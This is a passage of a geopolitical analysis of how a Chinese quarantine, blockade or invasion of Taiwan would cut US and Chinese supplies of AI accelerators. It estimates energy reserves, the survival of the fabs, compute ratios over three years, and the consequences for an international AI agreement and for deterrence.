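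Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is an act of war, unlike a quarantine. He added that China could justify a quarantine by alleging breaches of Chinese law, including in how Taiwan makes or exports chips.

Taiwanese officials believe that Chinese coast guard patrols east of the island are preparation for a blockade. The coast guard began regular patrols there in June 2026 and had publicised at least seven by the end of November (gCaptain, *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol*, 2026). In October, Chinese state media showed a patrol ship announcing by radio that it was enforcing the law (gCaptain, *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol*, 2026). Taiwan's government rehearsed its response to a quarantine in June, and President Lai Ching-te then ordered better communication with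 commercial ships (Focus Taiwan, *Lai orders stronger maritime resilience after China quarantine drill*, 2026). But Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) concluded that Taiwan is still better prepared for an invasion than for this sort of pressure.

A quarantine of shipping alone would not directly stop accelerator exports, because Taiwan's chips leave mostly on civilian aircraft, according to War on the Rocks. Korean memory can also arrive by air, but gas and coal for power generation have to come by sea. The fabs could run normally if tanker owners and their insurers accepted China's paperwork, but power shortages could begin within two weeks if they stayed away.

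China could probably keep a quarantine going for a long time. According to The Strategist, an Australian defence site, China's own trade would probably hardly suffer under a quarantine, but in a blockade shipowners might avoid nearby Chinese ports for fear of being caught in the fighting.

China could also extend the inspections to aircraft. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a scenario in which China orders planes bound for Taiwan to land first at Xiamen or Quanzhou, on the Chinese coast, and most air cargo companies stop flying. China also promises safe passage for shipments from TSMC's suppliers and to its customers, and for the coal and gas that fuel the fabs' power plants. TSMC could then keep working while Chinese inspectors decided who received its chips. If they held back accelerators bound for American data centres, American supply could nearly stop within weeks,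 even if every fab stayed open.

### Taiwan's energy and material reserves

Taiwan imports more than 97 per cent of its energy, and natural gas would run out first. Taipei Times (2026) put reserves early in the year at 10 to 11 days of gas, about seven weeks of coal and about 150 days of oil. Japan, by comparison, holds about two months of gas. Taiwan's legal minimum for gas will rise to 14 days in 2027, which would add only a few days.

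| Fuel | Share of Taiwan's electricity | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 43 per cent to almost half | 10–11 days |
| Coal | 30–35 per cent | 39 days to about 7 weeks |
| Oil | small | about 5 months |

The lower coal figure comes from Taiwan's economics ministry, which S&P Global cited in 2024. The estimates of how long reserves would last are based on average demand, so reserves would run down faster in hot weather. Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On* cites one researcher's estimate that the gas would last about 11 days in winter but only seven in summer. Another researcher thought the official figures were too pessimistic, because Taiwan could sharply reduce demand in a blockade.

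The war with Iran stopped Qatar's gas deliveries to Taiwan in 2026. In June, the state energy company CPC hoped they would resume in September if the Strait of Hormuz reopened, according to Liu (2026) in *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*. Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* that Taiwan's energy supply was still stable in late July. Taiwan presumably bought gas elsewhere. Buying from other countries would not help in a blockade, because tankers from every country would have to get past the same Chinese ships.

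Stocks of chemicals and spare parts are harder to judge, because TSMC does not seem to publish how long they would last. The light-sensitive resists used to print circuits come mostly from Japan, and some spoil within months, so TSMC can't store years' worth. Its lithography machines need parts from ASML in the Netherlands. Gas would probably run out before most of these materials, but a shortage of one chemical could stop a production line at any time.

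### A full blockade

*Lights Out?*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes 26 war games that CSIS ran of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The researchers first calculated what would happen if no imports arrived. Coal would run out in week 9, and electricity would fall to 20 per cent of its normal level, enough only for emergency services. By week 26 oil would have run out too, and electricity would be at 16 per cent. The Strategist quotes a passage from the same researchers that gives earlier dates, with coal gone after seven weeks and oil after 20. With larger stocks and other preparations, Taiwan could still have 80 per cent of its electricity in week 8.

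All manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop if Taiwan's electricity supply fell to 20 per cent of normal, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). Before then, Taiwan's government could choose to protect the fabs from power cuts. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the island's electricity. Once the gas ran out, Taiwan would have a little over half its normal supply, and TSMC would need about a fifth of that, rising to half if supply fell to the 20 per cent level.

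Keeping the fabs running while homes had no power would be hard to defend politically, and China might count on this. *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2025) describes a game in which China tries to wear Taipei down through friction rather than force.

If China closed the airspace too, packaging could also stop for lack of high-bandwidth memory, which would have to come from South Korea. Nvidia's stock in January 2026 would have lasted about two weeks.

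The table follows a blockade that stops both ships and aircraft, with no convoys getting through.

| Time | In Taiwan | New accelerators reaching American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | exports stop, fabs keep running | about 300,000 already in transit |
| Week 2 | gas runs out, and memory may too | up to 500,000 from inventories elsewhere |
| Weeks 3–6 | coal provides most of the power, some fabs may run | almost none |
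| Weeks 7–9 | coal runs out, chipmaking stops | almost none |
| Weeks 20–26 | oil runs out | almost none |

The first row assumes that a week's worth of accelerators is in transit at any time. Factories in Mexico and Texas would have more accelerators in half-built servers, but some of those servers would be missing other Taiwanese parts.

Far more accelerators would be stuck in Taiwan. Making an accelerator from a new wafer takes at least 16 weeks, so the production lines would hold about 4.7 million unfinished ones for American companies, roughly half of them already in packaging. Two more weeks of packaging could finish about 600,000, but these would have to wait for flights to resume. Finished dies keep for years in dry storage, but half-processed wafers can wait only hours between some steps. A sudden power cut would therefore ruin many of these wafers, though a planned shutdown would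 save more of them.

The United States might force supplies through a blockade. In one CSIS game, American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys from Japan while China attacked them offshore. Taiwan's electricity fell to 35 per cent of normal and had fully recovered by week 20, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. In a much worse game, China attacked the power grid and American air bases in Japan and Guam. The United States and Taiwan lost 33 warships and 153 merchant ships, and Taiwan could meet only 24 per cent of its demand for electricity. Fuel reserves might also run out sooner than planned, because CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* predicts that China would bomb them in the most likely blockade scenarios.

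Accelerator deliveries would take time to resume after a blockade. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, and the plant needed about six weeks to return to normal. If a 20-week blockade damaged nothing important and TSMC's lines needed the same six weeks, packaging plants could deliver accelerators made from stored dies about 14 weeks after the blockade ended and those made from new wafers after 22 weeks. American companies would receive very few new accelerators for about 30 weeks and would miss out on roughly 9 million. In practice, restarting TSMC's lines after 20 weeks would probably take longer than Samsung's restart did.

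### The 2022 study of chip inventories

Many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for "several months" without Taiwan, according to a confidential study that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned from McKinsey in 2022. Mickle revealed the finding in a February 2026 *New York Times* article, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. The association has not published the study, so outsiders cannot check how McKinsey counted the chips.

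The finding is weak evidence about the supply of accelerators in 2026. McKinsey did the work before the boom in AI spending, when many companies were building up stocks after the pandemic chip shortage. The work also considered how long companies could keep operating. A phone maker has to stop when it runs out of processors, but a cloud company can keep serving customers with the accelerators it already has.

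Inventories outside Taiwan might hold half a million accelerators, which is less than two weeks of normal American deliveries. Stockpiling more would be simple, but a three-month reserve would leave almost 4 million accelerators becoming outdated in storage when companies want to use every one they can get.

### An invasion

An invasion would stop flights and shipping on the first day. In a January 2023 CSIS war game, which Lu described in DIGITIMES, a Chinese bombardment destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. The Chinese navy then surrounded the island, and tens of thousands of soldiers crossed the strait. Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the invasion, but TSMC could hardly have kept making chips during the fighting.

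In an invasion, American companies would receive the same accelerators from transit and inventories as in a blockade. But the fabs would probably stop within days instead of weeks, even if no missile hit them. They use toxic gases, so managers would have good reason to shut them down and evacuate. Some workers would be called up to fight, and foreign engineers would try to leave. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, say that lithography machines might not run for even a day unattended.

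The fabs are also close to likely battlefields. Mickle notes that Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters and makes some of its N2 chips, is near the beaches best suited to a landing. The N3 fabs that make most new AI chips are in Tainan, near the south-west coast.

### Whether the fabs would survive

**Taiwan could destroy its own fabs.** Some American strategists have proposed that it threaten this to make an invasion less attractive. Yadav and Reason doubt that the threat would work, because China wants Taiwan for political reasons that matter more to it than chips. Destroying the fabs would wreck Taiwan's economy and might damage morale in the middle of a war. It would also remove one reason for the United States to help retake the island.

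**Disabling the machines seems more likely than demolishing them.** Yadav and Reason consider sabotage more credible than demolition because a few people could do it late in a war. For example, engineers could damage the masks used to print the circuits. Chen Ming-tong, then the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that if China captured the "golden hen", it would not be able to make the hen lay golden eggs. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could shut down its machines in Taiwan remotely. That would protect the technology without explosives, and ASML might later be able to switch the machines back on.

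**China could capture working fabs but would struggle to run them.** Defense Priorities, a think tank that opposes an American commitment to fight for Taiwan, argues that production could not last because the United States and its allies control essential supplies, including ASML's machines, and could cut them all off. The think tank has a political reason to play down the fabs' value to China, but Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, also said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable".

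China would need TSMC's engineers as well as parts, because the engineers know thousands of settings and fixes that no manual fully records. Some might flee or refuse to work, and others might quietly do the job badly. Collins and Erickson point out that forcing people to do something well is much harder than forcing them to stop.

China would also need chip designs it could manufacture. Masks for Nvidia's chips would be of little use unless China could obtain the memory and packages those chips need. China's own designers would have to adapt their chips to N3, which could take a year or more. Most of the design software they would need comes from American companies, although China could use existing copies and its own alternatives for some of the work.

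Chinese control of the fabs is more plausible if China gains them without a war. In Collins and Erickson's scenario, China surrounds the island with its forces, offers to buy 51 per cent of TSMC, and promises to end the pressure if Taiwan accepts. The machines would be undamaged and most of the staff would still be at work. The United States could try to cut off tools and materials, but American allies and companies would still want TSMC's chips. Collins and Erickson compare this with Western governments' reluctance to block Russian oil because of the cost at home. Yadav and Reason also doubt that the world would keep up sanctions for long.

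China would probably get few advanced chips from TSMC's fabs in the first year or two after a violent capture, but it might get many after a coerced sale. After such a sale, the United States would need China's permission to get new accelerators from Taiwan.

### How long rebuilding would take

Recovery time depends mostly on whether the machines survive. A fab that lost power but kept its equipment and staff might restart within months. If the machines were damaged, ASML and other suppliers would have to repair or replace them, and recovery time would depend on how many they could build.

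A 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries with ones elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion, but TSMC has expanded greatly since then. Wei's rule that a single fab takes three to five years assumes peacetime and help from Taiwan.

Lithography alone could make a full replacement take longer. SemiAnalysis estimates that making 180,000 N3 wafers a month would take about 120 EUV machines, or somewhat fewer with later versions of N3. ASML has recently shipped about 50 a year to all its customers. Replacing the machines for N3 would take it more than two years even if Intel, Samsung and the memory makers received none, and N2 would need many more machines. Five years seems optimistic for replacing Taiwan's advanced output, and it could plausibly take a decade if Taiwan's experienced engineers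 were also lost.

### What would continue in the United States

American production would not stop immediately. TSMC's first fab in Phoenix could keep making Blackwell dies, though at first it would have almost nowhere to package them. It would also lose support from TSMC's engineers in Taiwan and probably its usual source of masks. Intel's fabs could keep making its own processors, and its packaging plant in New Mexico could keep working on chips designed for Intel's packaging methods.

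American companies would lose TSMC's interposers and silicon bridges, Unimicron's substrates, and many of the circuit boards, power supplies and cooling systems that accelerators need. Memory would be scarcer too, because Micron, which had roughly a fifth of the HBM market in 2025, would lose its plants in Taiwan.

A blockade or invasion could also disrupt some Korean memory production. Rubin uses HBM4, and SK Hynix builds its HBM4 stacks on base dies from TSMC. If those dies stopped arriving, SK Hynix could make HBM4 only until its stock of them ran out. Samsung makes its own base dies, and SK Hynix makes its own for HBM3E, the older memory used in Blackwell. Memory for Blackwell chips fabricated in Phoenix would therefore be easier to find than memory for Rubin chips.

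A wider war could disrupt these suppliers too. Japan provides substrates, resists and insulating film, and China attacks American bases there in some of the CSIS games.

### The economic cost

McKinsey estimated in its 2022 study that cutting off Taiwan's chips would reduce American output by 11 per cent, or $2.5 trillion, and Chinese output by 16 per cent, or $2.8 trillion. Mickle also cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a conflict would cost the world more than $10 trillion. That estimate is for a war, which would disrupt trade and financial markets as well as chip supplies.

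Insurance Journal (2026) reports that industries using chips directly produce almost $6 trillion a year, or 5.3 per cent of world output. This figure is the output exposed to a shortage, not a forecast of the loss, since many of those industries also buy chips made outside Taiwan. McKinsey's estimate for the United States may now be too low, because AI has become much more important to American investment and share prices since 2022.

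## How the loss of Taiwan would change the balance between the United States and China

At the end of 2026 the United States has roughly nine times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries lost Taiwan's chips, that lead would probably fall to between five and eight times over three years. China would be very unlikely to overtake the United States in that time, because American data centres would keep the chips they already have.

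In the first year after the loss of Taiwan, American new compute, the AI computing power the country adds in a year, would fall by more than nine-tenths. American total compute, which is all the country's working AI computing power, would barely change, but the ratio of American to Chinese total compute would start to decline.

### Stocks and yearly additions

Analysts convert each chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, because China's own chips are much weaker than Nvidia's and a simple count would overstate China's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100 equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. A B200 counts as about 2.5 and Huawei's Ascend 950 as about a half. The stocks and flows below are in H100 equivalents unless given as numbers of chips.

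The world had about 20 million around the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the stock would grow by 30 million in 2026, to 50 million. That is plausible, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million in 2026, and Google's TPUs added 2 million in the third quarter.

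Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That gives the United States 36 million. The 72 per cent share is lower than the 80 per cent used earlier for American companies, partly because those companies also own chips abroad.

China's stock is harder to estimate. Ten per cent of 50 million is 5 million, but counting the chips by source gives less. ChinaTalk estimates that China had bought 460,000 legally, smuggled in 450,000 and made 900,000 itself. Chinese production in 2026 adds about 1.1 million, for a total of roughly 3 million before any new imports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If those were all B200s, they would amount to about 2 million H100 equivalents,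 over four times ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling. Four million therefore seems a sensible estimate, with a range of 3 to 5 million.

ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million chips because it includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. A ChinaTalk estimate based on demand for AI reached the same total, but only by assuming that 20 per cent of the fleet was in use at any time, so the agreement is weak evidence. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's computing power by over 60 per cent. The ratio here leaves out rented chips because Washington could order American cloud companies to cut off Chinese customers in a crisis. Counting a million of them as Chinese would reduce the current American lead from nine times to about seven.

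Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 chips in 2026 and could produce about 1 million a year by 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's domestic production, which implies 1.1 to 1.25 million chips a year for all Chinese designers, or about 100,000 a month. Even recent output is disputed, as Epoch thinks Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Domino Theory gives roughly 200,000.

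Imports are even more uncertain. A stock of 4 million implies that China imported or smuggled about a million in 2026, so the calculation assumes another 100,000 a month while Taiwan is open. That rate could change quickly. McGuire's paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the Trump administration announced plans in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. A year later, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Washington as choosing between striking deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls.

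| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 36 million | 4 million |
| Monthly flow with Taiwan | 2.5 million | 0.2 million |
| Monthly flow without Taiwan, averaged over three years | 0.08–0.6 million | 0.1 million |

The American flow with Taiwan is 72 per cent of estimated world additions in the last quarter of 2026. The flow without Taiwan is based on the earlier estimates for a Taiwanese refusal, with each chip counted as 2.5 H100 equivalents. A war would probably push the United States towards the low end of those estimates, since it could also disrupt supplies from Japan and South Korea.

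### How far China still relies on TSMC

TSMC made much of China's installed stock of AI chips. Of the 1.8 million chips ChinaTalk counts there, half are Nvidia and AMD chips that China bought or smuggled. About another quarter are Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Epoch AI reports that many of that chip's logic dies also came from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used the company Sophgo to buy about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, describes TSMC's failure to prevent this as massive.

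China's new chips depend much less on Taiwan. Huawei expects SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, to make most of the dies for the Ascend 950. Huawei shrank those dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC would have had to discard too many of the larger ones.

Foreign memory is now Huawei's bigger dependence. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch expects in 2026, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled memory from abroad. These are mostly the stronger 910C, so they provide about 40 per cent of the year's computing power. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and Huawei's output could dip in 2027 before Chinese memory makers catch up.

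Without Taiwan, China would therefore lose about half of its monthly flow, mainly foreign accelerators, and the United States would at first lose nearly all of its own. About 94 per cent of American GPU imports came from Taiwan as of January 2026, according to Chmura, an economics consultancy.

### The ratio over three years

The ratio after *t* months is

(US stock + US monthly flow × *t*) ÷ (Chinese stock + Chinese monthly flow × *t*)

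With Taiwan open, for example, the ratio after 36 months is (36 + 2.5 × 36) ÷ (4 + 0.2 × 36), or 11.3. For the cases without Taiwan, the American flow is the average up to each date, because most of the accelerators from Arizona's fabs and packaging plants would come in the third year.

| Case | Start | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 36 months with chip failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan open | 9.0 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
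| Taiwan lost to both | 9.0 | 6.9–7.4 | 5.6–6.7 | 5.1–7.6 | 4.5–7.8 |
| Taiwan lost, China also loses foreign tools and parts | 9.0 | 7.8–8.3 | 6.9–8.2 | 6.7–10.0 | 6.3–10.8 |

The United States starts with nine times as much computing capacity as China, so this ratio grows only when it adds more than nine times as much as China does. With Taiwan open, it adds 12.5 times as much. Without Taiwan, it adds less than nine times as much from the start, so its lead begins to shrink as soon as deliveries stop. In the high case, the lead reaches its lowest point after about two years, when American companies are receiving about 500,000 accelerators a month, and then widens again.

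If Taiwan stays open, the table probably understates the American lead, because it holds both flows constant. Epoch expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million a year by 2028, about a hundred times Huawei's. If strict enforcement also stopped all of China's imports, the ratio after three years would be 16.6 even if the American flow stayed constant. By contrast, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI computing power will rise from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031, which would leave the United States with less than five times China's computing power. It measures computing power in gigawatts of electricity, which favours China's less efficient chips.

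If both countries lost Taiwan's chip production, Chinese fabs would keep working. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt Chinese production less than Taiwan's, and that stopping it would be difficult without bombing the fabs. If that is right, China would add about 1.2 million in the first year, compared with 0 to 2.3 million for the United States. China could therefore overtake the United States in new compute within weeks, although the United States would keep its lead in total compute for years.

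**China would also lose foreign tools and parts.** The United States, Japan and the Netherlands would probably stop supplying Chinese chipmakers after an attack. The calculation assumes that this halves Chinese output, to 50,000 a month, though there is no good evidence for the exact figure. China has large stocks of equipment, and its import data suggest that it has built up significant capacity in deep-ultraviolet lithography, the older kind that SMIC uses, according to SemiAnalysis' *Sample Chipbook* (2026). Existing machines would keep printing chips until they needed parts that Chinese companies could not make.

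New memory plants would be affected sooner. Almost all the suppliers on Epoch's list of chip-stacking tools are from outside China, including Disco of Japan, Besi of the Netherlands and Applied Materials of the United States. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own machine for bonding chips in March 2026, but many other tools would also need to be replaced. If Chinese output stopped completely, the United States would keep its ninefold lead for two years even if it added nothing.

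China could retaliate by restricting exports. Chinese companies supply almost all the world's gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). China has also restricted exports of rare earths and magnets. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports Howard Lutnick's statement that the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to China to restart those shipments. Similar restrictions during a war could push American output towards the low case.

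### Chip failures and the chance of a reversal

Epoch's sales figures don't account for retired chips because sales have grown so quickly that old chips make up little of the total. That would no longer be true if Taiwan's fabs stopped production, so the table's last column assumes that both countries lose 20 per cent of their working chips each year, roughly in line with an average life of five years.

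In the low case, American total compute falls from 36 million to 21 million over three years. China's rises from 4 million to 4.7 million, because its new chips more than replace the ones that fail. China might do worse. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, so engineers would have to repair them without its help.

Reversing the balance within three years would require a much larger rise in Chinese output. To match the American low case after 36 months, China would have to make about 970,000 chips a month, nearly ten times the estimate used here. Allowing for chip failures on both sides, it would need to make about 730,000 a month. Even under the reading of the uncertainty most favorable to China, a starting stock of 5 million chips, the United States would still have 4.5 times as many chips as China after three years, before failures.

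The early 2030s are less certain. Epoch roughly estimates that, in an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million AI chips in 2030. If the United States were still receiving only 100,000 accelerators a month, China could roughly catch up by the end of that year. This combination is unlikely. China would have to expand its memory plants enormously during a confrontation with the countries that supply their tools, and the United States would have to make almost no progress in increasing its supply for four years.

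Counting chips in H100 equivalents also leaves out differences in software and memory bandwidth. Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run of its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. China does better in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast chips can run a finished model. Huawei's output reaches 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 when measured by bandwidth, compared with about 1 per cent when measured by computing power. The loss of Taiwan would therefore reduce the American advantage faster in running AI models than in training them.

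### Whether the compute gap tempts Beijing

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it, because an attack would hurt everyone who needs its chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American export controls have weakened the shield. China can no longer buy the best Taiwanese chips, so it has less to lose if they disappear. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they could slow the United States down by cutting off its supply of Taiwanese chips.

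The ratio gives this argument some support. Losing Taiwan would leave the United States with 42 to 45 per cent less total compute after one year than it would otherwise have had, and 54 to 69 per cent less after three. No other Chinese action, short of attacking the data centres, seems likely to reduce American compute as much. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that China's opportunity will shrink as TSMC's American plants become more independent, which they do not expect before 2030. Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027.

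An attack might still disappoint Beijing, because by the same figures the United States would have at least six times as much computing power as China a year later. American companies could build transformative AI with the chips they already had if it were only months away, and would have time to replace Taiwan's chip production if it were ten years away. An attack meant to slow American AI would work best if the decisive progress came roughly two to five years later, and Chinese leaders would have to be confident of that timing before starting a war.

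There is also little evidence that they think this way. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that Xi may regard talk of human-level AI as hype, and that China's economy and its military's lack of combat experience are good reasons for caution. In 2022, Chen Wenling, then an economist at a think tank under China's planning agency, made the clearest statement in favour of seizing TSMC. According to Domino Theory, she proposed it as a response to Western sanctions, so her statement is weak evidence of any plan to attack in order to win an AI race.

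If the gap does tempt Beijing, an agreement could make Taiwan safer by slowing the growth of the American lead. A production limit like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would leave China with much less to gain from stopping TSMC. The temptation would remain if an agreement let computing power grow rapidly and most of the new chips went to the United States.

### Mutual dependence as a deterrent

McKinsey estimated in 2022 that an attack on Taiwan could hurt China's economy more than America's. Epoch AI similarly estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China's factories put imported chips into phones, cars and machines, and most of those chips are unrelated to AI accelerators.

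This is the strongest evidence for the silicon shield, but the prospect of heavy economic losses does not always prevent war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023) accepts that this reliance makes an attack more economically damaging, but predicts that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the damage.

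The dependence may also become more one-sided. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the United States would be much more vulnerable if China freed itself from Taiwanese manufacturing first. China has largely done so already for AI accelerators, since SMIC can make the dies for new Chinese AI chips without TSMC, although these chips are inferior. China still has a great deal to lose in ordinary electronics.

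An agreement could strengthen this deterrent by letting China buy accelerators made in Taiwan, but the sales would shrink the American lead in computing power. Suppose China bought 500,000 H100 equivalents a month for three years and made another 100,000 a month itself. It would then have 25.6 million, and the American lead would be about fivefold even if none of the chips China bought came out of American supply. Selling China enough chips to give it a large stake in Taiwan's safety would reduce the lead about as much as losing Taiwan in the low case. It would also give China more computing power for a breakout.

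### The case that chips matter little

The Council on Foreign Relations points out that China wanted to take control of Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips. It also doubts that China could run captured fabs, which would make them a poor prize. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, despite their warning, agree that politics will influence Beijing's decision most.

Past crises fit this view. In August 2022, China held its largest military exercises around Taiwan in decades after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Washington did not impose sweeping controls on AI chips until two months later. Domino Theory similarly lists American arms sales and Taiwan's domestic politics as the usual triggers for Chinese military pressure.

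Politics explains China's desire for Taiwan better than it explains when or how China might act. Because of AI, a Chinese leader who had already decided to take the island might act sooner, or choose a blockade that stopped chip exports over a slower campaign of political pressure. Chips probably have a modest effect on whether China attacks and could have a larger effect on when.

If chips matter little to Beijing, an AI agreement can do little to prevent a Taiwan crisis. The agreement would have to survive a crisis that began over an election or an arms sale. The risk to it would come from how both countries reacted to the sudden loss of accelerators.

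### American onshoring and Taiwan's protection

Many Taiwanese fear that the United States will care less about defending them once it can make its own chips. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that the Trump administration's forceful push for domestic production has damaged Taiwanese trust in the United States.

The fear seems premature because accelerators made in Arizona still depend on Asian packaging. Stimson argues that AI could even strengthen the shield for now, because the United States needs more Taiwanese chips than before and American and Taiwanese companies are investing heavily together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use this dependence to argue for stability, both at home and in Beijing.

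Onshoring would also make an attack on Taiwan less useful to China as a way of slowing American AI. In the calculation above, the United States has 5.1 times as much computing power as China after three years if it can finish few chips without Taiwan, and 7.6 times as much if its plants and those in South Korea work well. But onshoring would also give the United States one less reason to defend the island. Which effect is larger depends on why the United States would fight. It supported Taiwan for decades before the AI boom, for reasons that would remain after the fabs moved. The transition could still be dangerous, because China can see the construction schedules in Arizona and might prefer to act before the plants open.

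New American fabs have another disadvantage for an AI agreement. Taiwan can refuse to supply chips for a breakout, but TSMC's plants in Phoenix would have to follow American orders. The agreement's other members would therefore see these fabs as extra breakout capacity, even if the United States had built them only to protect against a blockade. China could try to slow them through the equipment rules in an agreement like MIRI's, but that would keep the United States dependent on Taiwan and leave the island more exposed to the temptation that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe.

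### Whether a Taiwan crisis would cause a breakout

A cut-off would give the United States a reason to break out quickly, because its lead and its total compute would be largest on the first day and then shrink. An American president who expected the agreement to collapse anyway might prefer to use the chips for forbidden training while they gave the greatest advantage. This training would not require any new accelerators.

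The United States would also have strong reasons to wait. The ratio falls by only about a quarter in the first year, so it would not have to decide within days. Without new chips, American companies could not quickly replace data centres lost to sabotage or attack, and a breakout might provoke either. The government would also want much of its computing power for the war and the economy. In Gan's model, stopping the flow of chips makes a breakout take longer, which gives other countries more time to respond.

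China would gain on the United States every month for at least the first two years, so the balance of computing power alone would give it little reason to hurry. But Chinese leaders would know that the American advantage was temporary. They might fear a US breakout and begin secret training because they expected the United States to do the same.

Washington, in turn, could see a blockade as the first step of a Chinese breakout. A blockade would be a poor way to start one if AI could advance decisively in a few months, because China would begin the race with a ninth of the computing power, but it would make more sense in a race lasting several years. Domino Theory describes a feedback loop in which each country sees the other's defensive moves as offensive. A halt in chip deliveries could start such a loop even if China had acted for reasons unrelated to AI.

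Inspectors in the data centres would be the best protection against this. TSMC's production records would become useless once its lines stopped, but records from American and Chinese data centres could still show whether either side had begun a forbidden training run. For this to work, each government would have to keep admitting the other's inspectors during a military confrontation. If either expelled them, the other would have to assume that a breakout might already be under way. The United States would feel more pressure to respond in kind, since its lead would be shrinking.
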